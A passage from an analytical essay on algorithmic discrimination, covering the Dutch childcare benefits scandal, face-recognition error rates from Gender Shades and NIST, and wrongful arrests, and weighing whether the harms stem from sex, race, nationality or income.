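This is some of the best evidence for the statistical account, because changing the target nearly doubled Black patients' share while the data stayed the same. A supporter of the thesis could argue that the choice of spending reflects insurers' priorities, which may be true, but insurers' interest in costs is not specifically male, and both Black women and Black men were disadvantaged.

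### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in claiming childcare benefits. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to check. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that an official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores.

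The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

The model caused only part of the harm. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it. The authority also demanded repayment of a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they had more to repay, and some lost their homes.

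In this case, officials chose to treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk. This is disparate treatment, not the result of scarce data or a misleading proxy. Their institution's suspicion of foreigners entered the software, as the transmission claim requires. But the indicator separated Dutch people from everyone else, so it applied to Germans as well as Moroccans, and none of the official findings suggest that the suspicion was specifically male.

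### From face analysis to wrongful arrest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows how often each program was wrong. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which tested the updated programs in August 2018.

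| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test faces, so a program could score well on them while making errors on many darker-skinned people. The companies quickly reduced the errors after outside researchers published them, which suggests that the companies had not looked for the problem before.

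Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. It came from Megvii, a Chinese company, so the pattern can occur without a Western workforce. The results do support the narrower claim that developers had treated lighter-skinned people as typical.

Police use a different kind of software, which tries to identify a person by comparing two photographs. In 2019, NIST, the US government's standards agency, reported that most such programs performed differently for different groups. False matches, in which a program mistakes one person for another, were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. But several programs from China had low rates of false matches for East Asian faces. This is a natural experiment in which the data and the developers both changed, and so did the favoured group. We cannot tell from it which of the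 two mattered, though NIST thought that training data was a likely cause.

NIST now publishes results for each facial recognition program separately. *FRTE Demographics* summarises how errors in comparing pairs of photographs vary by age, sex and race. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a whole database. Accuracy still depends on which program a police force buys. Biometric Update reports that in the related task of estimating age from a face, gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest programs in May 2026.

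Small error rates matter more in a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two people from one group once in every million comparisons, and two people from another group ten times as often. Searching a million photographs from each group would produce about one false match for the first group and about ten for the second.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had wrongly matched a poor image from a shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out from a set of photographs. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of carjacking after another false match. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to *Face Recognition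 Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* by FAS, an American science policy group. The paper lists at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving face recognition as of March 2026. Most of those arrested whose names are public are Black men.

The number of wrongful arrests depends on both a program's error rates and how many men and women police search for. NIST found that false matches were more common for women than for men, and from that alone, we would expect more wrongful arrests of women. But if a program were twice as likely to make a false match for a woman, and police searched for nine times as many men, it would produce 4.5 times as many false matches for men.

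Police chose to make arrests based on these matches. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, a safeguard that would help even if the software never improved.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. FAS reports that federal regulators said false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

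### Who was harmed

| System | Who lost out | Status of the evidence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Women, if recruiters acted on it | Press report with anonymous sources | Records mostly from men |
| Tools that predict reoffending | Women | Comparisons of scores with rearrests | Tools built mainly on men |
| Facebook job advertisements | Women for some jobs, men for others | Experiments and two official findings | Predictions of who would respond |
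| Apple Card | No group identified | Official finding of no unlawful discrimination | Differences in credit records |
| Health-care score | Black patients | Study of medical records | Spending used in place of need |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Foreign nationals and poorer families | Official findings | Officials' choices and harsh rules |
| Face recognition by police | Mostly Black men | Documented arrests | False matches and trust in them |
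| Workday | Black, female, older and disabled applicants, allegedly | Undecided lawsuit | In dispute |

Sex is central to the first three cases, but women were the main group harmed in only two of them. The gravest proven harms, such as wrongful arrest and ruinous debt, depended more on race, nationality or income than on sex. Many of the people harmed were Western men, including Robert Williams, a Black American harmed by a system that was less accurate for Black faces.

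A supporter of the thesis can answer that it concerns dominant Western men, a group that does not include Williams. This reading fits the arrests better, but mostly because of race. In the Dutch case, nationality and income mattered most, and a Dutch woman with a good salary was at much lower risk than a Moroccan man without one.

These cases are not a representative sample, because journalists, campaigners and lawyers look for harm to disadvantaged groups, and a screener that slightly favoured women would be less likely to attract a complaint. The cases show that such harms happen, but not how often or what share of them falls on women.
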